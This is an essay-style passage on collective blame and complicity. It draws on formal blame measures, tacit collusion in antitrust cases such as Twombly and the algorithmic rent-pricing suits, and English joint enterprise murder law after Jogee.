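Bystanders in these cases often have the same excuse, that acting alone would have made no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a formula that shows how far this excuse can go:

degree of blame = δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the harm would have been if the person had acted differently, judged by what he believed or should have believed. The extra cost of acting differently is c. N is a number greater than any of the costs, and the larger N is, the less the cost counts as an excuse.

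In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) apply this to 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. If any one man had held back, the odds would hardly have changed, so his δ and his blame are both close to zero. Yet together the fishermen could have saved the fish, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner put the blame of such a group, treated as a single agent, close to 1, which is far more than the individual shares add up to.

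Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate the group's blame from how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. The fishermen as a group have little blame if they have no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The two then divide the blame among the members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. A member's share is the average amount by which the group's blame rises when he joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

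Friedenberg and Halpern use this method because it is the only one that meets three conditions they consider reasonable. The shares must add up to the group's blame. They must not depend on people's names. If someone adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, his share must be at least as large in the first.

Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl are at a party and see a friend leading a barely conscious woman towards a bedroom. If nobody steps in, the friend will certainly rape her. He would ignore one man who objected, but two objecting together would reduce the chance of rape to 10 per cent, so δ is 0.9. Each man who steps in would suffer 10 units of embarrassment and trouble, and N is 100. A third man's help would add to the total embarrassment and trouble without making the rape any less likely.

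One man alone could achieve nothing, so his blame as a group of one is zero. For any two men, or for all three, the group's blame is 0.9 × (100 − 20) / 100, or 0.72. The blame rises from 0 to 0.72 when the second man joins, whatever the order, and the first and third men add nothing. Each man comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the blame, or 0.24.

| Situation | Group | Adam | Ben | Carl |
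|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two could stop him | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Two could stop him, but only if one is Carl, whose flat it is | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Ben has already objected, and either of the others could have joined him | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

Carl's share doubles when nobody can succeed without him. When Ben has already objected, the group's blame is higher because stopping the rape would have taken only one more man's effort. Ben's own share is zero, which agrees with Schmid's judgment about the passenger who asked for help. The man who commits the rape isn't in the table. He is fully to blame for it, and the bystanders' shares don't reduce his blame.

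Under this method, people can share the blame for a group's decision even if they opposed it. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that rejects a good bill by five votes to two. A member who voted against the bill gets a 0.073 share of the blame, and a member with the same beliefs who voted for it gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

Requiring the shares to add up causes problems in larger groups. Any of Feinberg's thousand swimmers could easily have saved the drowning man alone. Their blame as a group is about 1, so the Shapley value gives each of them about 0.001. But a swimmer who watches a man drown doesn't become a thousand times less blameworthy because 999 other people are watching too. Friedenberg and Halpern recognise that Cooper, who gave the example of the stew, would probably reject the requirement. They also mention that courts sometimes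 let an injured person recover all the damages from any one of several wrongdoers, though they think this reflects considerations other than blame. The method is more useful for comparing people in the same situation, such as Carl and Adam, than for measuring how much blame each deserves.

This measure doesn't support blaming men in general, because four billion men have no practical way to coordinate. It puts their blame as a group close to zero, like that of the fishermen with no common language.

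### Young's alternative: a duty without blame

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong response to many harms of this kind. The main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so a customer could not trace her effect on any particular worker. Young calls this a structural injustice, in which many people follow accepted rules and pursue their own goals, and together leave large numbers of others open to domination or deprivation.

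Young still blames people who do wrong directly, such as factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers. She thinks it is usually inappropriate to blame the customer, but the customer can't say that the factory has nothing to do with her. By taking part in the system, she acquires a responsibility to help change it. She shares this responsibility with everyone else who takes part, and they can meet it only by acting together.

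Bryant thinks this explains men's relation to sexual violence better than May and Strikwerda's argument. The rapist is to blame for the rape, and other men have a duty to help change the norms and practices that make rape more common. Women also take part in these practices, so on Young's account they share the duty, but Bryant argues men have a special responsibility. One reason might be that men are often better placed to influence other men. A student who mocks a newcomer for not sleeping with a woman may care more about what his male friends think than about a lecture from the university.

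Young's account also fits the exceptions better. It lets us ask a man who has never made a sexist joke to support a better complaints procedure without accusing him of anything. A man who already campaigns against rape is doing his share. We might ask little or nothing of a man who is recovering from an assault himself.

The main objection is that Young lets contributors off too lightly. According to *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum was an early critic of Young's separation of responsibility from guilt. Nussbaum argued that if people have a duty to act and do nothing, it must be possible to blame them once the time for acting has passed. Young agreed that we should criticise people who take no action, or not enough, but didn't want to call this blame. She worried that blame makes people defensive, so they do even less.

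Beck accepts that this may be true of people who have just learned of their connection to an injustice. But he thinks indifference is now the more common problem, and that blame may work better against it than gentler language. He adds that people can work for change in many ways, so it is normally unreasonable to blame someone for failing to take one particular step, though we can blame them for doing nothing.

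This seems right, as long as we are clear about what the blame is for. A coach who ignores complaints about his players' treatment of women fails in his duty to deal with those complaints, and the women who made them have good reason to resent him. But he is not guilty of a rape that one of the players later commits without his knowledge.

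## Telephone companies that did not compete: acting alike or acting together

The heads of four telephone companies can meet and reach an agreement, which four billion men cannot do. BellSouth, Qwest, SBC and Verizon grew out of the regional monopolies that the break-up of the American company AT&T created in 1984. In 1996 Congress opened their territories to competition by making each company share its network with newcomers and allowing the companies to move into one another's regions. They fought the newcomers, and none of them moved into a neighbour's region in any significant way, so each kept its hold on its own customers.

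Two subscribers, William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus, sued on behalf of almost everyone with a local telephone line. They relied on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own not to compete does not break this rule, so the customers had to claim that the four companies had agreed not to compete. They based this claim mainly on the companies' similar behavior. Souter (2007), writing for a majority of the US Supreme Court in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, held that this was not enough even to let the case go ahead.

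### One pattern, two explanations

Souter's main reason was that parallel conduct fits equally well with a conspiracy and with several companies responding sensibly to the same market. The 1996 law made each company rent its equipment to rivals at wholesale prices, so each had a strong reason to obstruct those rivals whatever the other companies did. If obstructing rivals in parallel were a sign of conspiracy, Souter wrote, customers could accuse almost any group of competing businesses.

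It is harder to explain why the companies stayed out of one another's territories, since each gave up customers it might have won. Souter answered that they had grown up as monopolies and probably liked it that way. He thought the natural explanation was that they were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". He acknowledged that if an industry had never had official monopolies and was easy to enter, the same pattern could well point to an agreement.

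Souter also considered cost. Once a case passes this stage, the customers can demand documents and question executives. In a large antitrust case this is so expensive that companies may pay to settle even a weak claim. Souter required the customers to give enough facts to suggest that a search would find evidence of an agreement, but they did not have to show that one was probable.

Justice Stevens dissented. He accepted that independent decisions would have been lawful, and was willing to suppose that an agreement was unlikely. But the customers had alleged one, and the companies had not yet had to deny it. The customers had also quoted Richard Notebaert, the head of Qwest, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory could bring in "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The majority replied that they had quoted only part of his reported remarks, and that he had called the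 idea commercially unsustainable in the same newspaper article. Stevens would have let the customers question Notebaert himself, along with an executive from each of the other companies.

The justices disagreed about when a suspicion entitles someone to answers, not about what makes an act joint. Outside a courtroom, asking takes little effort, so Stevens's view is the better one. The theft of a phone is a good reason to ask Jake and Barbara what they saw. An odd remark is likewise a good reason to ask what a person meant, but it is not yet a reason to blame anyone for a conspiracy.

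### How rivals can hold back without agreeing

Game theory shows how "sitting tight" can work. Suppose two companies, East and West, decide every year whether to stay in their own territory or invade the other's. If both stay at home, each earns 10 that year. If both invade, each earns 2. If only one invades, it earns 18. Each company's strategy is to stay at home until the other invades, and to compete every year after that.

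Whether this lasts depends on how much the companies care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 a year from now. If East stays at home for good, its earnings are worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

If it invades, it earns 18 once and 2 in every later year:

18 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 18 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

Staying at home is at least as good when δ ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 2), or 0.5.

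| Discount factor | Value of staying at home | Value of invading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 36 |

A company that values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's will therefore stay in its own territory purely out of self-interest, without communicating with its neighbour. Economists call this tacit collusion. American courts call it "conscious parallelism" and do not treat it as unlawful in itself.

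Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals are slow to notice an invasion. If West needs an extra year to respond, East earns 18 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71. Companies can sustain restraint more easily when they can watch one another more closely.

The example does not rule out a secret deal between the telephone companies, because the same earnings would sustain one. It also does not show how the restraint began. If each company expects the other to invade every year, and would earn less than 2 by staying at home while the other invaded, then competing is also stable. Rivals who are already competing may have to talk before they can stop, but the telephone companies started out in separate territories and only had to stay in them.

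Some lawyers have wanted to treat tacit collusion as an agreement because customers pay just as much. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that a company which keeps its price high in the hope that others will follow is making them an offer, which they accept by following. The antitrust scholar Donald Turner had objected in 1962 that a court can order companies to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore how their rivals will react. Customers may still resent a company for exploiting its position, but then they are blaming it for its own decision. The fact that every company gained and behaved in the same way doesn't show that they acted together.

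### What else courts look for

Courts therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement a better explanation than independent choice. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, named three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a company in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two prove little where a few companies dominate, since they all want high prices and each may avoid cutting its own because the others would do the same. Assurances are much better evidence. Both sides in *Twombly* also agreed that it would be suspicious if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the same moment, for no apparent reason other than an agreement.

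In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests accused several Atlantic City casinos of fixing room prices through a program called Rainmaker. The guests said each casino continuously fed the program its unpublished prices and bookings, and the program used everyone's data to recommend a price to each. The casinos accepted its recommendations 90 per cent of the time. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. This is surprising because casinos have usually sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers.

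A lower court dismissed the claim because it found a hub, the software company, and spokes leading to each casino, but no rim connecting the casinos with one another. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation but collusion for the casinos' confidence that nobody would undercut them. That goes too far, since East and West had the same confidence without colluding. The judges' argument about the data was stronger. A casino acting alone would normally hide its booking data from its rivals, but each casino allegedly supplied its data knowing that the others were doing the same.

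One group that supported the casinos asked whether petrol stations would be conspiring if they all put the same formula into a spreadsheet. They would not, because a spreadsheet does not pass one station's private figures to the next. The judges borrowed a better comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. She suggested that if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect every company's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably shouldn't be either.

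The ruling only allows the guests to look for proof. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that several district courts had dismissed similar claims, and in 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for Las Vegas hotels that used software from the same company. The two appeals rulings conflict less than they seem to. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that the Las Vegas guests had chosen not to argue that the hotels agreed with one another, so the judges considered only each hotel's contract with the software company. Those contracts did not require anyone to charge a particular price.

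### Landlords with the same software

The largest dispute of this kind concerns rents. Tenants sued the software company RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators of apartments, alleging that RealPage's program let landlords collude. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth almost $360 million. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. Souter had warned that companies might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them, so the payments are poor evidence of a conspiracy.

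RealPage also settled with the US Justice Department. It agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' unpublished data to recommend rents, according to ProPublica. Ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit did not join the settlement (Fortune (2025)), and a group of states told a court in North Carolina that their case should continue (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In New Jersey, a judge dismissed some of the state's claims in March 2026 and let others proceed (PYMNTS (2026)). In the District of Columbia's case, the judge cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). These cases have so far produced settlements and preliminary rulings, but no finding after a trial that the landlords conspired.

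California and New York passed laws in 2025 restricting the software directly, but a federal court has blocked part of New York's on constitutional grounds, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

How much blame a landlord deserves depends partly on what he knew. A landlord who handed over his own figures because he expected the others to keep their rents high joined a common effort, but one who bought the program to save time, without knowing that it used competitors' private figures, did not.

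### What a pact adds

In 1990 the American philosopher John Searle described a similar contrast between two groups of business school graduates. Both groups have learned that people help humanity most by pursuing their own profit. In the first group, each graduate sets out to get rich for that reason, knowing that the others will do the same. In the second, the graduates make a pact on graduation day that each will set out to get rich in order to help humanity. The two groups' careers may look exactly alike, but Searle thought that only the graduates with a pact share a collective intention. He concluded that a collective intention is more than a set of private intentions plus everyone's knowledge of them.

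People care about this difference in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of someone who has met with a lot of rudeness and would be far more alarmed to learn that the rude people had been working together. Joint efforts tend to be more stable and accomplish more than separate acts that happen to coincide.

The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses the idea of joint commitment to explain what a pact adds. People become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to do something with the others "as a body", and all of them know this. Nobody can then cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to rebuke anyone who breaks it. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other can fairly object, while a stranger who happened to be walking alongside could not.

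Without a pact, a graduate who gives up business to teach in a village school may surprise the others but owes them no explanation. Likewise, SBC could have retaliated if Qwest had entered its territory, but it would have had grounds to complain that Qwest had let it down only if the two had a pact. Notebaert's remark is intriguing because a company that merely fears retaliation has no need to say that competing wouldn't be "right". He may, however, have meant only that it would be bad business.

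Critics object that a pact to do wrong cannot bind anyone. A company that leaves a price-fixing ring is doing what it should, and its partners seem to have no right to complain. Gilbert replies that the obligation is not a moral one, so the partners can have a claim on the company even though it ought to leave. This is consistent, but it makes the claim seem to have little force. Customers can blame the companies for overcharging them without settling this dispute. A company that gives the others an assurance is partly responsible for what they do, because the assurance helps them continue. Bratman's account of shared intention, which does not require the obligation Gilbert describes, would also count the ring as acting together.

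In *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, Troquard (2025) proposes that a group brings something about together when its parts successfully assist one another in achieving it, as three people do when they lift a piano. The members need not even be aware of a common goal. If each telephone company was trying only to protect its own territory, the companies had no single result to help one another achieve. Troquard also holds that a group's responsibility does not settle whether any smaller part of it is responsible, so proof of a conspiracy among telephone companies would not show which of them had joined.

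### When a class or profession "acts in its own interest"

People make similar claims about much larger groups, saying that the rich keep taxes low, that doctors keep competitors out, or that an ethnic group looks after its own. Often the only evidence is the kind that was insufficient in *Twombly*, that the members gained and many of them behaved alike. But homeowners who vote against new flats may each be protecting the value of their own house, without considering other homeowners.

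In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups can be expected to do less for themselves than people suppose, because when a benefit goes to every member, each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Suppose a new law would be worth $1,000 to each of 100,000 dentists, and a $100 donation raises its chance of passing by one in 100,000. The donation is worth $1,000 to the profession but only one cent to the dentist who makes it. Olson likewise argued against Marx that a worker who would share in the gains of a revolution whether or not he took part has a selfish reason to stay at home.

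Small groups act together more easily because each member gets a large share of the benefit and the others notice who doesn't contribute. Large groups usually have to force their members to contribute or offer something that only contributors receive. Olson's examples included compulsory union membership and the help that medical societies gave their members against malpractice suits. He assumed that people are mostly self-interested, but many vote, march and donate out of loyalty or principle. So his argument doesn't rule out joint action by a large group, but it means that a shared interest is weak evidence of it.

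Better evidence that a group acted together would be an organisation that decides for its members, punishes those who disobey, or gets them to make sacrifices that only make sense if others make them too. For example, when a non-profit group in Washington began to offer prepaid medical care in the 1930s, the American Medical Association and its local society tried to stop doctors from working for the group and hospitals from admitting its patients. A jury convicted both organisations of conspiring to restrain trade but acquitted the individual doctors on trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1943. It is fair to say that organised medicine acted in its own interest in this case, but not that every American doctor did.

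The same goes for an ethnic group. From 1954, white businessmen in the American South formed Citizens' Councils to resist school desegregation. Members sacked Black employees who signed petitions for desegregation, refused them credit, and pressured white people who disagreed. The councils had officers, meetings and a plan, so we can blame them and the people who carried out the plan. A white shopkeeper who refused to join and kept giving credit to his Black customers had no part in that plan.

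## Joint enterprise murder in England: when companions share the guilt

In the early hours of 10 June 2011, Mohammed Hirsi stabbed Paul Fyfe to death in the hallway of a house in Leicester. Hirsi's friend Ameen Jogee was outside with a bottle, hitting a car and shouting at Hirsi to do something to Fyfe. Jogee never touched Fyfe, but a jury convicted both men of murder.

In England and Wales, anyone who intentionally helps or encourages a crime (an accessory) is guilty of the same crime as the person who carries it out (the principal). The lookout outside a bank is guilty of robbery, and so is someone who supplied the gun and stayed at home. People often call this "joint enterprise", especially when several defendants are on trial for one killing. Joint enterprise matters most in murder cases, because murder carries a mandatory life sentence and the judge normally decides only how many years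 the prisoner must serve before being considered for release.

Few people object to convicting the lookout of robbery, but cases are more difficult when one companion goes further than the plan. Suppose two burglars break into a house and one of them stabs the owner. In 1984 the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, laid down a rule for such cases. Under that rule, the other burglar was guilty of murder if he had foreseen that the stabbing might happen and carried on with the burglary, even if he did not want or intend it.

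### Why foresight was not enough

Jogee and Hirsi had spent the evening drinking and taking drugs. According to Naomi Reid, who lived in the house and was in a relationship with Fyfe, Jogee had picked up a kitchen knife earlier that night and talked about stabbing another man. She later texted Jogee not to bring Hirsi back, but both men returned within minutes. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen. Jogee leaned past him and said he wanted to smash a bottle over Fyfe's head, but Fyfe was too far away.

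Following the 1984 rule, the trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi while realising that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that this direction was wrong. An accessory to murder must intend to help or encourage the principal to kill or to cause really serious injury. Foresight is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong evidence, but a jury may decide that someone foresaw the stabbing without intending to assist it.

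One reason was that the old rule made it easier to convict the accessory than the killer. Hirsi was guilty of murder only if he intended at least serious injury, while Jogee merely had to realise Hirsi might intend it. The judges also thought the 1984 court had misread the earlier cases and overlooked several others. In one case from 1831, two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other thief unless the two had set out with a shared purpose of using extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them.

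An intention can be conditional. Armed bank robbers may hope the staff will hand over the money quietly, but still intend to shoot if somebody resists. If one of them then shoots and kills a guard who resists, a jury can convict them all of murder, provided it is sure that the others had agreed, even tacitly, to shoot in that situation.

The best-known defence of the old rule came from Lord Steyn and Lord Hutton in 1997, in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Steyn argued that joint crimes easily escalate, and that the law would be much less able to control them if prosecutors had to prove exactly what each accessory intended. Hutton added that an accessory to a bank robbery has time to think beforehand, while the gunman has to decide in a moment whether to fire at a guard.

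Hughes and Toulson replied that the gunman also had time to think before he took a gun with him, and that a young man who joins his friends in a bar fight may have no time at all. They knew of no objective evidence that the law before 1984 had failed to protect the public. Without the old rule, an accessory who joined in an attack without intending serious harm would still normally be guilty of manslaughter if the victim died, and a judge can impose a life sentence for that. This seems a sufficient answer to Steyn, whose argument shows why such people should be punished but not why they should be convicted of murder.

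The Supreme Court called it "hopeless" to argue that Jogee was guilty of neither murder nor manslaughter. At a retrial in September 2016, a jury acquitted him of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

### Standing there and joining in

In 1882 an English court quashed the assault convictions of three men who had been in the crowd at an illegal prize fight. The jury had heard that their presence was enough to prove that they had encouraged the fighters, but the court reasoned that a person can watch a fight without encouraging it. Hughes and Toulson relied on this case when they wrote that neither presence nor association necessarily proves assistance or encouragement, and that "guilt of crime by mere association" has no proper place in English law.

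But presence can be a way of helping. Most people are bolder with friends beside them, and a victim facing six people has less chance of escape than a victim facing one. Someone who adds to the numbers to intimidate the victim is taking part, even if he never touches them. On a security camera, though, he may look exactly like a friend who is standing there because he doesn't know what else to do.

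Prosecutors have good reason to want such a doctrine. When several people kick a man to death, they might all escape conviction for the killing if nobody can find out whose kick killed him. The doctrine lets the prosecution convict a defendant by proving that he was either a principal or an accessory, without proving which. This would help with 24 of the prisoners in Nesson's yard, but the one who hid in the shed was neither a principal nor an accessory, and the doctrine offers no way to identify him.

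A person can also avoid guilt by withdrawing in time. In a 1672 case, three men rode out to commit a robbery, but one left the others at Hounslow. Later that day, the other two robbed someone about three miles away. The man who had left was not guilty of that robbery, because any encouragement he had given had lost its effect.

Some prosecutions after *Jogee* have rested on little besides presence at the scene. The Guardian reported on research by Waller and Sultan, who described a murder case against seven boys in which the evidence against five was almost entirely their "voluntary presence". Waller and Sultan blamed overzealous charging and a failure to weed out weak cases before trial.

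### Rap videos as evidence

If it is unclear what a defendant did at the scene, prosecutors may turn to what he was like beforehand. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, notes criticism of "gang narratives" in its consultation *Homicide Offences* (2026). Critics say that prosecutors sometimes treat aspects of Black youth culture, such as clothes and rap music, as signs of gang membership, and use the supposed membership to argue that a defendant encouraged the killer. The charity APPEAL has made a similar complaint about how courts interpret young people's messages and poses. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Joint Enterprise* cites an example from APPEAL's report, the "money phone", a stack of banknotes held to the ear.

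In 2016 the criminologists Patrick Williams and Becky Clarke published a survey of more than 200 prisoners with joint enterprise convictions. About four in five of the Black and other minority ethnic prisoners said the prosecution had described them as gang members, compared with about two in five of the white prisoners. The difference is large enough to need an explanation, although these are prisoners' own accounts of their trials and some of them may really have belonged to gangs.

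How strongly a rap video suggests that a boy joined in a group attack depends on how many innocent friends have appeared in one too. To take invented figures, suppose that 60 per cent of boys who join in such attacks have appeared in a rap video, and so have 50 per cent of the friends who were there but did not join in. If a jury first thought it 50 per cent likely that a boy had joined in, learning about his video should raise that only to about 55 per cent. If he had sent a message an hour earlier asking who was coming to get the victim, that would be far stronger evidence, since few boys who meant to stay out of the attack would have written it.

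Evidence about a gang can be relevant. A feud may explain to a jury why a group crossed the city to find a particular boy and why he was attacked. But a gang's motive does not show that everyone who knew its members shared it that night. Using gang evidence to suggest that they did brings back guilt by association, even if the judge has correctly told the jury that association is not enough.

### The figures for 2025-26

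The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, now publishes yearly figures on joint enterprise. According to the Howard League (2026), a penal reform charity, the CPS prosecuted 538 defendants in 188 joint enterprise cases of homicide and attempted homicide in 2025-26. Most defendants were under 25, and almost one in five were children. Three of the cases involved defendants aged 10 to 13.

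Black people made up 17.7 per cent of the defendants but 4.0 per cent of the population at the 2021 census. For Asian people the figures were 12.8 and 9.3 per cent. The CPS had no record of ethnicity for just over a fifth of the defendants, so the true shares may be higher. Leaving those defendants out raises the Black share to about 22 per cent.

A comparison with the whole population cannot show how much of this gap comes from decisions by police and prosecutors, because it doesn't account for who took part in group violence. Comparing suspects who faced equally strong evidence would be more useful. The Howard League also points out that the figures don't show how many of the children were accessories, the defendants people worry about most.

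The Crown Prosecution Service says it monitors these cases because they are complex and a conviction has severe consequences. It correctly stresses that a person must have assisted or encouraged the crime with the relevant intent. But finding out whether juries are convicting people on weak evidence of intent requires examining trials rather than counting defendants.

### Alex Henry and the older convictions

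People convicted before 2016 did not automatically get a new trial. Defendants normally have 28 days to appeal. Anyone who asks to appeal later because a court has corrected the law must show that they suffered a "substantial injustice", and showing that the judge gave the jury the wrong test is not enough.

Hughes and Toulson defended this requirement on the grounds that the earlier courts had faithfully applied the law as it then stood, and that a jury that found foresight might well have found intention too. They gave the example of a driver convicted of dangerous driving shortly before a court ruled in 1971 that the offence required fault. If he had been allowed to appeal late, everyone convicted of the offence over several years could have done the same. The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025) adds that few prosecutors had relied on foresight alone, so it is rarely clear which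 route a jury took to its verdict.

Later in 2016, the Court of Appeal explained in a group of cases that the test would be hard to meet if the planned crime was violent and must have involved a weapon, since a person who joins such an attack probably intends serious harm. By February 2025, only two appeals of this kind had succeeded. One was by John Crilly, whose companion in a burglary had killed the householder with a punch. After his appeal succeeded, Crilly pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

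Alex Henry's application failed. In 2014 a jury at the Old Bailey in London convicted him and Janhelle Grant-Murray of murdering Taqui Khezihi and wounding his brother Bourhane. The incident lasted 47 seconds, according to Byline Times (2019). In *Autism and the criminal law*, Henry's barrister, Gerry (2026), writes that Henry threw a punch and his phone, ran away, and learned only later that a friend had used a knife. Henry is serving life with a minimum of 19 years. After he was sentenced, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen diagnosed him with autism, which the jury had not known about.

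In 2017 the Court of Appeal refused Henry leave to appeal. In joint enterprise cases, The Justice Gap explains, the court asks whether the change in the law would have affected the outcome of the trial. It decided that Henry had not suffered a substantial injustice, and it did not accept Baron-Cohen's evidence. The judgment, as quoted in Libertas Chambers' *Joint Enterprise Murder and Persons with Disabilities*, also refers to Henry's "significant history in relation to behavioral problems" since at least 2002, and to several earlier assessments for mental illness.

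Henry's lawyers say the court mistook signs of autism for bad character. They also argue that judging him by what he foresaw was especially unfair, because autistic people can find it hard to predict what others will do. Two more experts have since confirmed the diagnosis, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

The diagnosis is most relevant to what Henry foresaw, and foresight is no longer the test. Under the corrected law, a jury would have to decide whether he intended to help someone cause really serious injury, and it would matter greatly whether he knew about the knife. Juries normally decide what a defendant intended, and none has considered Henry's intention under the corrected law and with knowledge of his diagnosis. The appeal judges may still be right that a properly directed jury would have convicted him. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed a better test, which would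 let people appeal if they might not have been convicted under the corrected law. It planned to publish final recommendations in 2026, according to City AM's *Law Commission proposes criminal appeal reforms as CCRC faces fire*.

By December 2026, Henry's case was back before the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice to the Court of Appeal. The Commission had turned him down before, as had the European Court of Human Rights.

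### A shared intention to attack

These cases raise the philosophical question of what makes a companion a participant. Bratman's account of shared intention offers a fairly exact answer. *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan 2021) sets out the account's three conditions. A street attack can illustrate each one.

Suppose Dean, Kit and Rob walk to a bus stop to beat up Liam, who has insulted Dean. Neil happens to be walking home with them.

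| Condition | How the attackers meet it | Someone who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they beat Liam up | Dean, Kit and Rob all want the three of them to do it | Neil, who only wants to get home |
| They intend to do it because of one another's intentions, and their plans fit together | Kit blocks the pavement so that Dean can reach Liam | A stranger with his own grudge, who runs up and punches Liam at the same moment |
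| All this is common knowledge | They talked it over on the way | A fourth friend, who secretly wants to join in but whom the others expect to stay out of it |

Now suppose that Dean stabs Liam with a knife he had in his jacket and had not mentioned. On Bratman's account, the three shared an intention to beat Liam up but not to stab him, because Kit and Rob did not intend a stabbing, Dean's plan did not fit with theirs, and the knife was not common knowledge.

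Under English law, Kit and Rob's guilt would depend on what they intended. If they meant only to give Liam a few bruises, they would normally be guilty of manslaughter. If they meant to break his legs, they could be guilty of murder, even though nobody had mentioned killing him. Their ignorance of the knife would be evidence about what they intended, but it would not automatically excuse them.

The law also covers people who share no plan with anyone. A passer-by who sees what is happening and deliberately trips Liam as he runs away has helped the attackers without their knowing it. The passer-by is to blame for that, so Bratman's conditions cannot be necessary for complicity. The conditions are also so demanding that Collins and de Haan think most members of a looting mob would not meet them.

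### Kutz, and the shout that nobody heard

In *Complicity* (2000), the American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz required less. He argued that a person takes part in a group act if he intends to do his share of something he sees as a joint project, and the others see it in much the same way. Kutz holds him accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference he makes, because people who join in this way express their own aims through one another's actions. If Rob stands guard so that Dean can hit Liam, he can't say that Dean's punches have nothing to do with him.

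A leading example in the book is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned much the same without any one of them. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the fire. Kutz's principle avoids this result, but it does not cover acts outside any plausible version of the shared goal, or consequences that nobody in the group could reasonably expect.

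Critics object that it must matter whether someone made a difference. The British legal philosopher John Gardner argued that accomplices make a difference of their own, through what they lead or help the principal to do. Collins and de Haan compare a man who runs down a street shouting that it is ripe for looting with one who shyly follows the crowd into a shop that others have broken into. Kutz holds both men accountable for the same looting but allows that one may be more to blame.

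English courts come close to Kutz on this point. The prosecution must prove that a defendant gave encouragement, but not that the encouragement had any effect. In a 1985 case, a woman had hired a man to kill her romantic rival. He testified that he had decided not to go through with it, but had gone berserk when the victim screamed. The woman was still guilty of murder. In a crowd, too, it will often be impossible to show that one person's encouragement had an effect.

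But suppose that Rob shouts "Hit him!" from across the road and a passing lorry drowns him out. He deserves blame for trying to encourage the attack, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can allow for this because it depends on what a person believed his action would do. It is harder to see why Rob should be responsible for Dean's punches if he had no plan with Dean and no effect on him. Kutz is more convincing about people who joined the project beforehand, because even those who turned out not to be needed had offered the others their support.

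### What for, and how much

Part of this disagreement comes from treating blame as a single quantity. Collins and de Haan, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, distinguish the scope of blame, which is what a person is to blame for, from its degree, which is how much he is to blame. In Feinberg's example, only the drunk driver who hit the pedestrian is to blame for the injury, but the other drunk drivers may deserve the same degree of blame.

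When a group does harm, each member might be to blame only for his own contribution, for some of the others' contributions as well, or for everything the group did. Kutz thinks anyone who intentionally takes part is to blame for everything the group did. Collins and de Haan think the answer depends on how closely the members are connected, and they describe three factors that extend a person's blame to more of what the group did.

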